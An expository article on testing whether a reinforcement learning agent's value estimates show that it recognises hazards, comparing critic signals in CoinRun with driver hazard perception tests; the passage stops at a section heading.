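# Testing whether an agent's value estimates show that it recognises hazards

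## What a value estimate is, and what a hazard perception test measures

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games or control robots, among other things. With each action, many of these agents also produce a value estimate, which is a prediction of how much reward is still to come. Sometimes that estimate drops shortly before an accident, which can look like evidence that the agent recognised the danger.

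Road safety researchers have worked for decades on a similar problem, which is how to tell whether a driver notices a hazard early enough to do something about it. A hazard is something in the scene that will cause harm unless the driver, or the agent, changes what they are doing. Since researchers can't directly observe what a driver notices, they built hazard perception tests, in which people watch traffic film and respond as soon as they notice a hazard developing. Much of what the researchers learned about scoring early responses and checking whether the scores are valid also applies to agents.

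### Reward, policy and value

An agent acts in discrete time steps. At each step the world is in some state, which is the whole situation, including the agent's own position. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, a single number the designers assign to the outcome. The reward can be zero at nearly every step. In chess, for example, the natural scheme is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ends.

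The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. It usually gives each action a probability. In a particular state, for example, the agent might jump with probability 0.9 and keep walking with probability 0.1.

The return is the total reward from a given moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A ten-step delay cuts a reward to about a third of its worth when γ is 0.9, but reduces it by only about one percent when γ is 0.999.

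The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^{2} R_{t+3} + \cdots \mid S_t = s \right]$$

Here π is the policy, $S_t$ is the state at time t, $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that might happen if the agent keeps following π.

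The small π indicates that V measures how well this particular agent will do from a state, given its own habits, rather than how dangerous the state is. Suppose a clumsy agent dies at half the pits it meets and a practised agent dies at one in a thousand. Compared with flat ground, a pit straight ahead should halve the clumsy agent's value and leave the practised agent's almost unchanged. So a perfectly accurate value estimate may hardly drop in front of a hazard if the agent is very likely to jump over it.

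### How the critic learns, and what the actor does with its output

Agents have to estimate V in all but the smallest games, because computing it exactly would mean averaging over every possible future. The critic produces this estimate and is typically a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one number. The actor holds the policy and chooses the action. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms use this division, according to the review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025).

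The critic learns by comparing each estimate with the one that follows it. Say it rates the present state at 0.90. The agent acts, receives no reward, and lands in a state that the critic rates at 0.80. With γ at 0.999, a better-informed figure for the earlier state would have been 0 + 0.999 × 0.80, or about 0.80, so the first estimate was roughly 0.10 too high. The general form of this gap is the temporal-difference error:

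$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

Training moves the earlier estimate by a small fraction of δ. With a fraction of one tenth, 0.90 becomes 0.89.

When the agent dies, no reward can follow, so the value of what comes next is zero and the error equals everything the critic had predicted. The estimate for the moment just before death drops. The next time the agent passes through a similar moment, that lower estimate reduces the estimate for the moment before it, and so on. Over many plays, low values spread backwards from the collision to the sights that usually precede one. Practical systems blend errors over many steps, which makes the spread faster. A critic can therefore learn to give early warning of hazards even though nobody labels them for it.

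During training, the actor learns from the same error. A positive error makes the action the agent has just taken more likely in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely. After training, an actor of this kind computes action probabilities from the state without any input from the critic, so deleting the value output would not change the agent's actions. In many designs, though, the actor and critic share most of the network's layers, and only the last layer splits into a value and a set of action probabilities. Information that lowers the value may therefore also affect the actions, but it doesn't have to.

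### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game that is a useful running example. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, with a single coin at the far right. The hazards between them are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom. Touching any of these kills the character at once. The level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

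A program generates each level from a number called the seed, varying the level's length and how often obstacles appear. Cobbe and colleagues used generated levels to measure how agents cope with levels they have never played. This method suits hazard testing equally well, because a tester can generate as many buzzsaws in unfamiliar levels as they need for statistical analysis.

The agent sees a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character, rather than the full state. A still picture doesn't show motion, so Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the top left corner whose shades give the character's horizontal and vertical speed. Their CoinRun agents had no memory, so the critic could use only the current picture. A buzzsaw outside that picture can lower the value only through what the critic has learned about how many hazards a stretch of level tends to hold.

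The coin brings the only reward, a fixed positive amount. Call it 1. Death carries no penalty; it only costs the agent the coin. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999 because a near-perfect agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. If the agent takes the coin on the Tth step from now, the return is $\gamma^{T-1}$, and if it never takes the coin the return is zero. The value then splits into two factors:

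$$V(s) = P(\text{coin} \mid s) \times \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T-1} \mid \text{coin}, s\right]$$

The left-hand factor is the chance of finishing the level. The right-hand factor is a discount for the time it takes, about 0.95 when the coin is 50 steps away and about 0.61 when it is 500 steps away. People often describe the value in CoinRun as the agent's estimated chance of finishing, which is a good approximation near the coin but a rough one at the start of a long level.

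Over a short stretch of play, though, discounting barely changes the value. Delay alone would lower it from 0.90 to 0.80 only if the agent needed nearly 120 extra steps to finish. If the critic is reasonably accurate, a drop that large within a few steps means the agent's chance of finishing has fallen.

An agent might be running to the right with a value estimate of 0.93 when a buzzsaw comes into view. Over the next few steps the estimate falls to 0.90, 0.84 and then 0.70. The agent jumps late and hits the blade. Almost anyone who looked at a trace of these estimates would say that the agent saw the buzzsaw. If the agent had cleared the blade and the estimate had recovered, they would say that it saw the buzzsaw and dealt with it.

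*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, that often ended its games by entering lava. Partly because 71.84% of the states just before lava entry had negative values, the paper suggests that the agent "recognized that health degeneration was near". That may well be right, but a hazard rarely appears without other things that could lower the value estimate. When a buzzsaw appears, for example, the agent may be halfway through an awkward jump, or the scenery may resemble places where it has died before. A single trace of the value estimates can't separate these effects from the effect of the buzzsaw.

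### The driver's test

*Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, a February 2026 review by Raftery and Wundersitz for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, describes the usual form of the test. A person watches clips of traffic filmed from the driver's seat, most of them between 7 and 60 seconds long. The person clicks a mouse, presses a button or taps a screen when a crash looks likely, or when the car carrying the camera may have to brake, slow down or turn. Experts decide in advance at what point in each clip the hazard first becomes identifiable. The time from that point to the person's response is the response latency, and the person's score is their average latency over all the hazards.

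Britain uses a points version for its driving licence. According to the government's page for learners, *Hazard perception test*, the test has 14 clips with 15 developing hazards, two of them in the same clip. A developing hazard is something that would make the driver take action, such as changing speed or direction. The page gives the example of a parked car, which counts as a developing hazard only when its indicator starts to flash and it begins to pull out.

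Each hazard is worth up to five points, depending on when the test-taker clicks within the hazard window. This window runs from the first usable cue to the last moment at which the driver could still avoid harm. Raftery and Wundersitz explain that scorers divide it into five segments. A click in the first segment earns five points, a click in the last earns one, and a click outside the window earns nothing. Wrong clicks don't lose points, but anyone who clicks continuously or in a pattern gets zero.

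Raftery and Wundersitz report design principles from Wetton and colleagues (2011), one of which is that a hazard perception test should separate people by their skill at perceiving hazards, not by their speed of response. A good clip therefore needs cues that come before the hazard itself, such as a pair of feet visible under a parked van. A driver who clicks a full second sooner than another does so because they saw the feet and realised someone might step out, not because their reflexes are faster.

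A click has two weaknesses as evidence. It doesn't show what the person was responding to, which could be something harmless on the other side of the road. It also depends on the person's response threshold, which is how much danger they need to see before they click. A cautious driver and a bold one can notice the same cyclist at the same moment and click at quite different times.

The hazard prediction test deals with both weaknesses. The film cuts to a black screen at about the moment the hazard becomes identifiable, and viewers have to say what happens next. They earn points for the right answer, so neither fast reactions nor a cautious temperament should affect the score.

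For an agent, a fall in the value estimate replaces the click. This makes some things easier, because the estimate is available at every step and there is no need to guard against cheating by repeated clicking. But the scorer, rather than the test-taker, now sets the response threshold by deciding how large a fall counts as a response.

Another difference, which no scoring rule can fix, is that drivers get instructions. The tester tells them what a hazard is and asks them to click when they notice one, so a click is an answer to a question about hazards. The critic in CoinRun gets no such instructions. It is trained on reward, and hazards affect that training only because a dead character collects no coins. A tester who treats the critic's output as an answer about hazards is therefore assuming a connection that the instructions establish in the driver's test.

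### What it takes to validate a test

Scores on a hazard perception test could depend on eyesight, or on how familiar someone is with a computer mouse. Validating the test means showing that the scores depend on the skill it was designed to measure. Researchers usually check reliability first, and then whether the scores are related to something outside the test.

A test is reliable if its scores are consistent across clips. If people who do well on half the clips do no better than anyone else on the other half, we can learn very little about them from their total score. Test designers often measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which gets closer to 1 the more the scores on different clips rise and fall together. High reliability is necessary but not sufficient, because a test of pure clicking speed would also give consistent scores and have nothing to do with traffic. For an agent,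 the corresponding worry is that someone has picked the one buzzsaw where the value estimate changed as expected.

A known-groups comparison takes groups that researchers already believe to differ in a skill and checks whether the test separates them. For drivers, the groups are nearly always novices and experienced drivers. Raftery and Wundersitz found more studies in which tests passed this check than studies in which they failed it. They also found that studies define the groups inconsistently. The "novices" in one study had up to eight years of driving experience, while drivers in another counted as "experienced" after only one. Passing is weaker evidence that a test measures the skill than it seems, because experienced drivers also differ from novices in many other ways, most obviously age.

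Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome that people care about. For drivers that outcome is crashes, and there is some evidence that hazard perception scores are linked to them. This evidence is hard to collect because crashes are rare, so a study needs thousands of drivers. Many crashes also reflect nothing about the hazard perception of the driver being studied, who may have been hit from behind while stopped at a red light. The evidence is clearly easier to collect for agents, since an agent can play ten thousand levels and a log can record every collision.

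### The claim, split in two

"It saw the buzzsaw" runs together two claims that need different evidence.

The claim that an agent recognises a buzzsaw as a hazard means that its value estimate falls because of the buzzsaw itself, and early enough for the agent to act. Either part can be true without the other. If the value falls only one step before contact, it may be responding to the buzzsaw, but too late for the agent to avoid it. An earlier fall may be a response to a cramped stretch of level where the agent tends to do badly, and would have happened without the buzzsaw. The hazard perception test for drivers is a very useful guide to measuring timing. To find the cause, a tester has to change the scene or the network and observe how the value changes.

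The other claim is that the agent is aware of the hazard, meaning that information about the hazard is available to it for predicting events and choosing actions. This implies nothing about conscious experience. The awareness claim could still be in doubt even if the recognition claim is true. The value is one number, so a drop of 0.10 for a buzzsaw looks the same as a drop of 0.10 for lava, and neither shows where the danger is or which move would avoid it. The actor also takes no input from the critic during play, so the value could fall at every buzzsaw, on time and because of the buzzsaw, while the agent ran straight into it.

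## Choosing which signal to test

The value estimate is the obvious signal to start with. Before interpreting a fall in the estimate, a tester should work out how far it ought to fall when the agent recognises a hazard. For a skilled agent, the expected fall is often very small, and a different signal may then suit the test better.

### How far the value should fall

Suppose a buzzsaw is in view. Let h be the probability that the agent comes to harm on it under its own policy. Let $V_{ok}$ be the value if the agent gets past unharmed and $V_{fail}$ the value if it doesn't. An accurate critic then gives

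$$V = (1-h)\,V_{ok} + h\,V_{fail}$$

With no buzzsaw there, the value would be $V_{ok}$. The dip caused by the buzzsaw is the difference between the two:

$$\text{dip} = V_{ok} - V = h\,(V_{ok} - V_{fail})$$

The dip is the chance of harm multiplied by the value lost if it occurs. In CoinRun, $V_{fail}$ is 0 because a dead character collects no coin. If $V_{ok}$ is 0.95, a weak agent that dies at 15% of its buzzsaws should show a dip of 0.15 × 0.95, or about 0.14. A skilled agent that dies at 0.5% of them should show a dip of about 0.005. Both figures assume a perfectly accurate critic, so the thirtyfold difference comes entirely from how well the agents jump.

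A dip of 0.005 is probably too small to find in a single trace. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant test of an agent that does household tasks in a text game. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, so the value is exactly the probability of success. For 195 pairs of actions available at the same moment, Gao and colleagues checked whether the critic gave the higher value to the action that led to success more often. It did so for 57% of pairs. The median difference between its two values was 0.008. The critic was right for only 53% of pairs in the half with the smaller differences, compared with 71% in the quarter with the largest. These figures may understate the critic's accuracy, because Gao and colleagues estimated each success rate from only three continuations, but it would still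 be unwise to base a test on such small differences.

A recognised hazard may leave almost no dip because the agent is skilled or because the harm barely reduces its reward. If the designers of a delivery robot never penalised scratched furniture, $V_{fail}$ is nearly equal to $V_{ok}$, and the robot could scrape along a table leg while its value stayed level. A very poor agent also has little reward to lose, because it was unlikely to succeed anyway. With $V_{ok}$ at 0.1 and a 50% chance of dying, the dip is only 0.05.

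Discounting also shrinks the dip when the harm is far off, multiplying it by $\gamma^k$ if the harm is k steps away. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 0.37 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.90 when γ is 0.999, so the weak agent's dip of 0.14 would shrink to 0.05 and 0.13 respectively. In CoinRun, where the only reward comes at the end, discounting shrinks $V_{ok}$ by the same factor, so dividing the dip by $V_{ok}$ cancels the discount and leaves h. That doesn't work in a game that gives rewards along the way, because the early rewards keep $V_{ok}$ high.

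The formula compares the value with what it would have been without the hazard, which isn't the same as the fall visible in a trace. If the critic's estimate already reflected a 50% chance of a buzzsaw on the next stretch, half of the dip happens before the blade appears, and the weak agent's value should fall by only 0.07 when the blade does appear.

### Falls with no hazard present

The value can also fall when nothing dangerous is near. In a game with many coins, it falls as the agent collects them, because less reward is left, and it reaches zero at the end of a perfect run.

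A distant goal has a similar effect on robot critics that essentially measure the distance to completion. *ValueFormer* (2026) points out that the value in RECAP, a method for improving robot policies with a learned critic, counts the steps left until the task is complete. The value would then be low at the start of a long, safe job, and it might drop when the robot pauses or takes a detour.

Uncertainty can also lower a value estimate. A critic trained to predict average returns gives the same estimate to all the situations it can't tell apart. If a CoinRun character jumps so high that the ground leaves the picture, the critic has to average over safe floor and lava, so the estimate may drop even if the floor is safe.

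Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, show that a low value can be a very poor indicator of failure. They tested released robot models that predict, among other things, the value of a planned sequence of actions. Starting from successful demonstrations, they altered the actions and ran the altered sequences to see which still succeeded. On one set of long tasks, 97.5% of the failing sequences had a value of 0.5 or below, but so did 99.7% of the successful ones, so the low values on failing sequences were not evidence that the models had detected failure. A likely reason is that the training targets discount the final reward by the number of steps remaining, which keeps values low throughout a long task.

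On another set of tasks, the same kind of model completed 98.4% of its episodes, but the average value of successful sequences was only 0.002 higher than that of failing ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one success and one failure, the success had the higher value 49.7% of the time. So a model may perform a task well even if its value estimates don't separate good actions from bad ones.

Critics built to measure progress can also miss setbacks. In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared many robot value models and found that a model could score well on tracking forward progress yet respond poorly when a task went backwards. In one example, the value rises while a video of the task plays in reverse.

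### The gap between action values

The skilled agent's dip is tiny because the agent almost always jumps. What would happen if it didn't jump is as bad as ever, and a second kind of value captures this. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its own policy afterwards. The ordinary value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action:

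$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Suppose for simplicity that, at the last moment when a jump would clear the blade, jumping always works and running on is always fatal. Then Q is 0.95 for jumping and 0 for running on. The skilled agent runs on with probability 0.005 and the weak agent with probability 0.15, so their values are 0.945 and 0.81. The gap between the two action values is 0.95 for both agents, and the dip is that gap multiplied by the probability of running on. Practice lowers that probability, which shrinks the dip but leaves the gap unchanged. A real weak agent would also fail some of its jumps. If one in ten failed, its gap would be 0.86, which is still easy to see.

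Some algorithms learn action values directly. CoinRun agents of the kind described earlier have only a state-value critic, but *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) notes that one-step rollouts are enough to estimate the action values. The tester copies the game, tries each action for one step, and adds the reward to γ times the critic's value for the resulting state. Gao and colleagues did this with their text agent. At each step they sampled four actions from the policy, tried each in a copy of the game, and carried out the one whose next state had the highest value. The agent succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% when it took a majority vote among the four. The critic evidently held useful information that the agent wasn't using to choose its actions.

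In CoinRun, the gap is a poor measure of early recognition because it will tend to appear only near the end of the hazard window. Ten steps before the blade, running for one more step does no harm because the agent can still jump on the next step. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) makes the general point that an agent can easily return to its original course after one deviation in some domains but not in others.

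A tester can get round this by forcing the character to keep running for several steps, then reading the value while the character is still alive. If the character hits the buzzsaw before the reading, the zero comes from the game, so the result shows that the buzzsaw is deadly but not that the critic had recognised the hazard.

### What counts as a critical state

Researchers have long used gaps like this to find "critical" or "important" states, where the choice of action matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the best action value exceeds the average over all actions by more than some threshold. Their example is a car on a motorway, where small changes of speed or direction hardly matter until the vehicle in front brakes hard. Other researchers subtract the worst action value instead of the average, as *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual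 Trajectories* (2024) describes. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls that difference "riskiness". *Critical-State RL* (2026), which looks for the moments worth training on in agents that use software tools, still includes a version of the best-minus-average gap in its definition, averaging over the actions of a reference policy.

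For a hazard test, it's better to compare two named actions than to average over all of them. Suppose an agent has five actions and three of them include a jump. The average action value at the buzzsaw is 0.57, so the best-minus-average gap is 0.38, even though jumping is worth 0.95 more than running on. Adding more jump actions would shrink the gap further, but the buzzsaw would be just as dangerous.

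The tester's choice of wrong action also matters. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) measure how much worse the outcome gets under the most damaging small error in a robot's action, which they find by training a second policy to push the robot off course within a fixed limit. In a demonstration of a robot picking up a hammer, their measure peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. The best-minus-average gap missed that moment and peaked later, during contact. Arbitrary actions can be disastrous at times when the robot would never take them. This comparison rests on one plotted demonstration, but the reasoning applies to CoinRun, where running on is a mistake that agents do make.

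When no action values are available, some researchers use the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. They disagree about whether low or high entropy marks a critical state. Huang and colleagues use low entropy, because the policy strongly favours one action there. *CARL* (2025), a training method for agents that act over many steps, uses high entropy, because several actions have similar probabilities. At the buzzsaw, the skilled agent's entropy is low and the weak agent's is higher, so either rule would confuse the hazard with the agent's skill. The low-entropy rule also depends on training. Huang and colleagues rewarded their agents for acting randomly wherever doing so would lose little reward. Without that incentive, an agent may settle on one action everywhere, and low entropy would no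 longer distinguish critical states from others.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check these measures. It defines true criticality as the expected loss of reward if the agent takes random actions instead of its own for n steps in a row, and estimates it by replaying the game many times from the same point. The paper compares this with quick substitutes, such as the difference between the highest and lowest action values, in the Atari games Pong and Beamrider. The relationship was noisy and weak, and for one Pong agent the substitute seemed to understate the importance of a range of situations.

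They still got useful safety margins from the substitute by calculating, for each of its levels, how many random actions the agent could very probably take without losing more than a set amount. For one Beamrider agent, the lowest 5% of these margins contained 47% of its losses. True criticality depends on the game and the policy, regardless of the critic's estimate, so it can't show that the agent recognises a hazard. It is, however, a good yardstick for judging whether the critic's action gap is large at the right moments.

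### Splitting the value by reward component

Many reward schemes add up several parts, such as points for progress and a penalty for crashing. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) train a critic to predict each part separately. These predictions add up to the total value, so when the total drops, you can trace the drop to the part that caused it. If the progress component drops and the crash component doesn't change, the critic is predicting slower progress rather than a crash.

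However, the crash component also depends on the agent's skill. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the predicted crash penalty hovered around zero once the agent had learned to land. It sometimes went above zero, which can't be right because crashing never earns a reward. They could prevent this error by constraining the sign of the prediction, but a crash value near zero is correct for an agent that hardly ever crashes.

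Their influence measure works more like the action gap. It records how much removing one component changes the direction in which the critic would adjust the action. In one run of a two-legged walker over rough ground, the forward-progress component dominated except at two points, where the failure component took over. At one, the walker was about to fall into a pit, and the failure component dominated until it had steadied itself. At the other, the walker was stuck, which is closer to meeting an obstacle than a hazard, so even this measure needs checking against the scene.

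CoinRun has only one reward component, the coin, so its reward can't be split. A designer could add a death signal with a weight of zero. The critic would learn to predict it, but the signal would give the policy no incentive to avoid death. If the new prediction shared layers with the rest of the network, however, training it could change what those layers represent, and the tester would no longer be testing the original agent.

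### Estimating danger separately

A death signal of this kind is already a danger estimate, meaning it predicts only harm. The simplest version estimates the probability that the agent will die within the next k steps. Distant goals and shrinking rewards can't affect it, so it avoids most of the false alarms described above.

An influential early design is intrinsic fear, which Lipton and colleagues first posted in 2016. The revised paper, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, addresses a problem of forgetting. Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, catastrophes disappear from its recent experience, the network's action values drift, and the agent starts making the old mistake again. Lipton and colleagues therefore train a second network, the fear model, alongside the first. Whenever a catastrophe happens,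 the algorithm puts the last few states before it on a danger list and the earlier states of that episode on a safe list. The fear model learns from equal numbers of each to output a score F between 0 and 1. The algorithm then subtracts this score, scaled by a constant λ, from the target for the action values:

$$y_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - \lambda F(S_{t+1})$$

The fear radius is the number of steps that count as "before" a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues found that a short radius didn't seem to help, because the model then raised its score only in states where the catastrophe was already inevitable. Likewise, when a tester chooses k for a danger estimate, k has to be large enough to include states where the agent can still avoid harm.

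The fear model's output, F, is not a true probability, because half of the model's training examples are dangerous. If 2% of all states belong on the danger list, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real risk of about 2%. The danger list also keeps states from early in training, when the agent was clumsy, so F may stay high at buzzsaws that the agent now clears easily. This is useful for detecting hazards but makes F a misleading measure of present risk. The algorithm also subtracts F from the training target, so a drop in the action values of an agent trained this way may come from the fear model rather than from lower expected reward.

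Later designs refined the labels. Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave each step before a failure a score that shrinks with its distance from the failure, but tested this only on balancing a pole on a cart. The 2025 and 2026 designs tend to estimate the danger of what the agent is about to do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) keeps a penalty critic in a separate network from the task critic and feeds it the unsafe action the agent proposed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) estimates the probability of staying safe for each option, a course of action lasting several steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts whether the system will stay safe over a fixed horizon, in one version from the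 state alone and in another from the state and action. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, use both kinds of estimate on robots, scoring the current camera view and the view expected after the proposed actions. A danger estimate that takes the action as input can show a gap between jumping and running on, just as action values do.

Training a separate network to predict death can't establish whether the agent recognises hazards. If that network predicts well, the picture contains enough information to predict death, but the agent's own network may not use that information.

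### Danger under the best possible play

The signals so far depend on how the agent itself will behave. Two ideas from 2021 start from the best possible behaviour instead.

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, study intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They define a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do, and a rescue state as one from which some course of treatment is certain to lead to recovery. They learn two sets of undiscounted action values, one with a reward of −1 for death and the other with a reward of +1 for recovery. All other rewards are 0. With its sign reversed, the death value of a treatment is the lowest probability of death that later choices can achieve after that treatment. A value of −1 marks a dead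 end. Because learned values contain errors, they also check the recovery value, which should be low too.

Fatemi and colleagues estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, and that the values indicated serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before doctors visibly intervened. The estimates come from past records, so nobody could check them by trying the alternative treatments.

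For the buzzsaw, the state's death value stays near zero as long as a perfect player could still jump, then drops abruptly to −1. It therefore gives no early warning, but it marks the end of the hazard window very precisely.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that, under mild conditions and for systems without randomness, any failure penalty above some finite size makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever it is avoidable. These policies still do the original task as well as safety allows. The size needed depends partly on discounting. If γ is 0.99, a failure 100 steps after the choice that made it unavoidable adds only about 37% of its penalty to the value of that choice. Massiani and colleagues warn that, in practice, a very large penalty can hamper exploration and make the learning problem numerically difficult.

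Adding a death penalty to CoinRun wouldn't fix the small dip for a skilled agent. A penalty of 1 makes $V_{fail}$ equal to −1, which raises the weak agent's dip to 0.29 but the skilled agent's to only 0.01. Retraining with the penalty would probably also make both agents more careful, which lowers h again. An optimal agent in a game without randomness never dies at an avoidable hazard, so its value shouldn't dip there, however large the penalty. The theorem is about which policies are optimal, and doesn't guarantee that a learned critic will react to a buzzsaw in time.

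### Matching the signal to the question

| What the tester wants to know | Signal to use | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent's expected reward fall because of the hazard? | Task value | The fall shrinks as the agent gets more skilled |
| Does the critic separate the safe move from the fatal one? | Gap between two named action values | It opens late, and the reading must come before contact |
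| Which part of the reward accounts for a fall? | Value split by component | It needs a reward with several parts |
| How likely is harm soon? | Danger estimate trained on the current agent's play | A separate network isn't evidence about the agent |
| Can harm still be avoided? | Dead-end value | It stays near zero until it is too late |

A quick calculation can decide between task value and the action gap. The tester runs the agent on a few thousand levels, measures how often it dies at buzzsaws, and multiplies that rate by the typical value on a clear stretch of level. The result is the dip in value to expect from an accurate critic. If the expected dip is well above the value's ordinary step-to-step variation, task value is the better signal, because it can fall early in the hazard window. If it isn't, a flat value trace is no evidence that the agent missed the hazard, and the tester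 should use the action gap between jumping and running on.

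## Choosing the hazards and marking when each becomes detectable

After choosing a signal, the tester needs situations in which to measure it. Designers of driver tests call each situation an item, which is usually one clip with one hazard. For an agent, an item is a short stretch of a level. The tester also has to mark the start and end of each hazard window to tell whether the agent's value estimate fell early or late.

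### What makes a good item

Wetton and colleagues wrote their five design principles, which Raftery and Wundersitz summarise, for tests of human drivers. Each has a counterpart for agents.

1. The test should measure only hazard perception. For an agent, this means choosing buzzsaws on plain, flat ground, because an awkward jump or a nearby lava pit could also lower the value.
2. The test should separate people by skill and not by response speed, so each item needs early cues, like the feet under the parked van. A critic has no reflexes to measure, but almost any trained critic will probably give a low value when the blade is one step away. An item that first shows the blade at that point can't tell a critic that anticipates from one that doesn't.
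3. The situations should be genuine. Staged scenes may lack the cues that precede real hazards, and may favour drivers who resemble the people who made the test. For an agent, it's safer to take levels from the generator that produced the training levels than to draw a few by hand.
4. The instructions should define a hazard and say when to respond. A critic takes no instructions, so the definition has to guide the tester instead. In CoinRun, a hazard could be anything that kills the character on contact. That leaves out a wall that traps the character until time runs out, just as many driver tests leave out sharp bends and fog by counting only conflicts with other road users.
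5. The test should catch inappropriate responses, including cheating. A critic doesn't cheat, but its value may dip every few steps whatever is in the picture. It would then score well on a test made up entirely of hazards.

The second principle matters most, as the designers of Britain's test found. In *The development of hazard perception testing*, Grayson and Sexton (2002) describe an earlier set of clips that gave consistent scores but showed no clear link with crashes. They suspected that many of the clips didn't require drivers to scan the road or anticipate anything, so they wrote a "blueprint" for new items. The scene had to be uncluttered, and a potential hazard had to develop into a real one. An experienced driver or trained novice had to be able to anticipate it by scanning ahead or to the side, so that reaction time alone didn't determine the score.

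### Film or computer graphics

The main argument for using real footage is that it contains whatever cues naturally come before a hazard. However, Raftery and Wundersitz note that a test may need hundreds of hours of film, that poor light rules out many scenes, and that some important hazards may never occur while the camera is running. Grayson and Sexton's team got few usable clips from driving around and filming, partly because careful driving kept the car out of hazardous situations. Staging events with highly trained drivers was more efficient, but the timing was so critical that the crew filmed several takes of the same event.

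Britain began replacing its filmed clips with computer-generated ones in 2015. Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025), in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, say this was because the old clips looked dated and designers wanted to add new kinds of vehicle, such as e-bikes, without another large round of filming. A designer can, however, make the cues too obvious, or too subtle for even a skilled driver to use. Experienced drivers outscored learners on the new clips overall, but that doesn't guarantee that every clip works.

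A skilled agent rarely gets into danger, so a tester who records its play will have the same trouble as the careful film crew. The tester can easily search thousands of generated levels for suitable buzzsaws instead, which keeps the surroundings that the generator normally puts around them. A simulator can also produce the same scene without the hazard, which is almost impossible with film. For a robot that will work in real kitchens, though, the argument for real footage is as strong as it is for drivers. The tester may need simulated scenes to find the hazard window and real footage to check that the value estimate responds to cues as they appear in the real world.

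### How driver tests mark the hazard window

In *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked a traffic police officer and a traffic safety expert to independently mark a window for each hazard, from the moment the hazard began to emerge to the point where braking or swerving would no longer prevent a collision. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

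Grayson and Sexton combined expert judgement with the responses of people who took a trial version. In one of their clips, a cyclist comes out of a side road, passes behind a van and reappears. Button presses clustered around 26 seconds into the clip, and checking the film confirmed that people were responding to the cyclist. The response window opens when the cyclist first becomes visible, before the van hides them. For the earlier set of clips, designers had grouped the presses into one-second intervals and looked for clusters in which more than half of the participants responded. The resulting windows lasted between one and seven seconds.

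Tests close the window at different points. Grayson and Sexton closed it when the hazard became obvious, which may be well before a crash is unavoidable. In an example from Helman and colleagues, the window opens when an emergency vehicle's blue lights and a narrow bridge are just visible, and closes when the vehicle has reached the bridge and the conflict is obvious. This works for ranking drivers, who all see the same clip, but it doesn't show whether a late response would still have been useful. For an agent, it is better to close the window at the last moment when the harm can still be avoided, because the agent has to recognise the hazard early enough to act.

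Designers also use trial results to discard weak items. According to Raftery and Wundersitz, a typical rule keeps a hazard only if 85% of experienced drivers identify it. A test for agents should not use this rule. Experienced drivers are a reasonable standard because we already have reason to think they perceive hazards well, but the test is meant to find out whether any agent does. If the simulator shows that a buzzsaw is visible and deadly, it should stay in the test even if every agent's value estimate stays level. The tester also should not use drops in an agent's value estimate to decide when the window opens, because the agent would then appear to respond on time by definition.

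### Finding the window in a simulator

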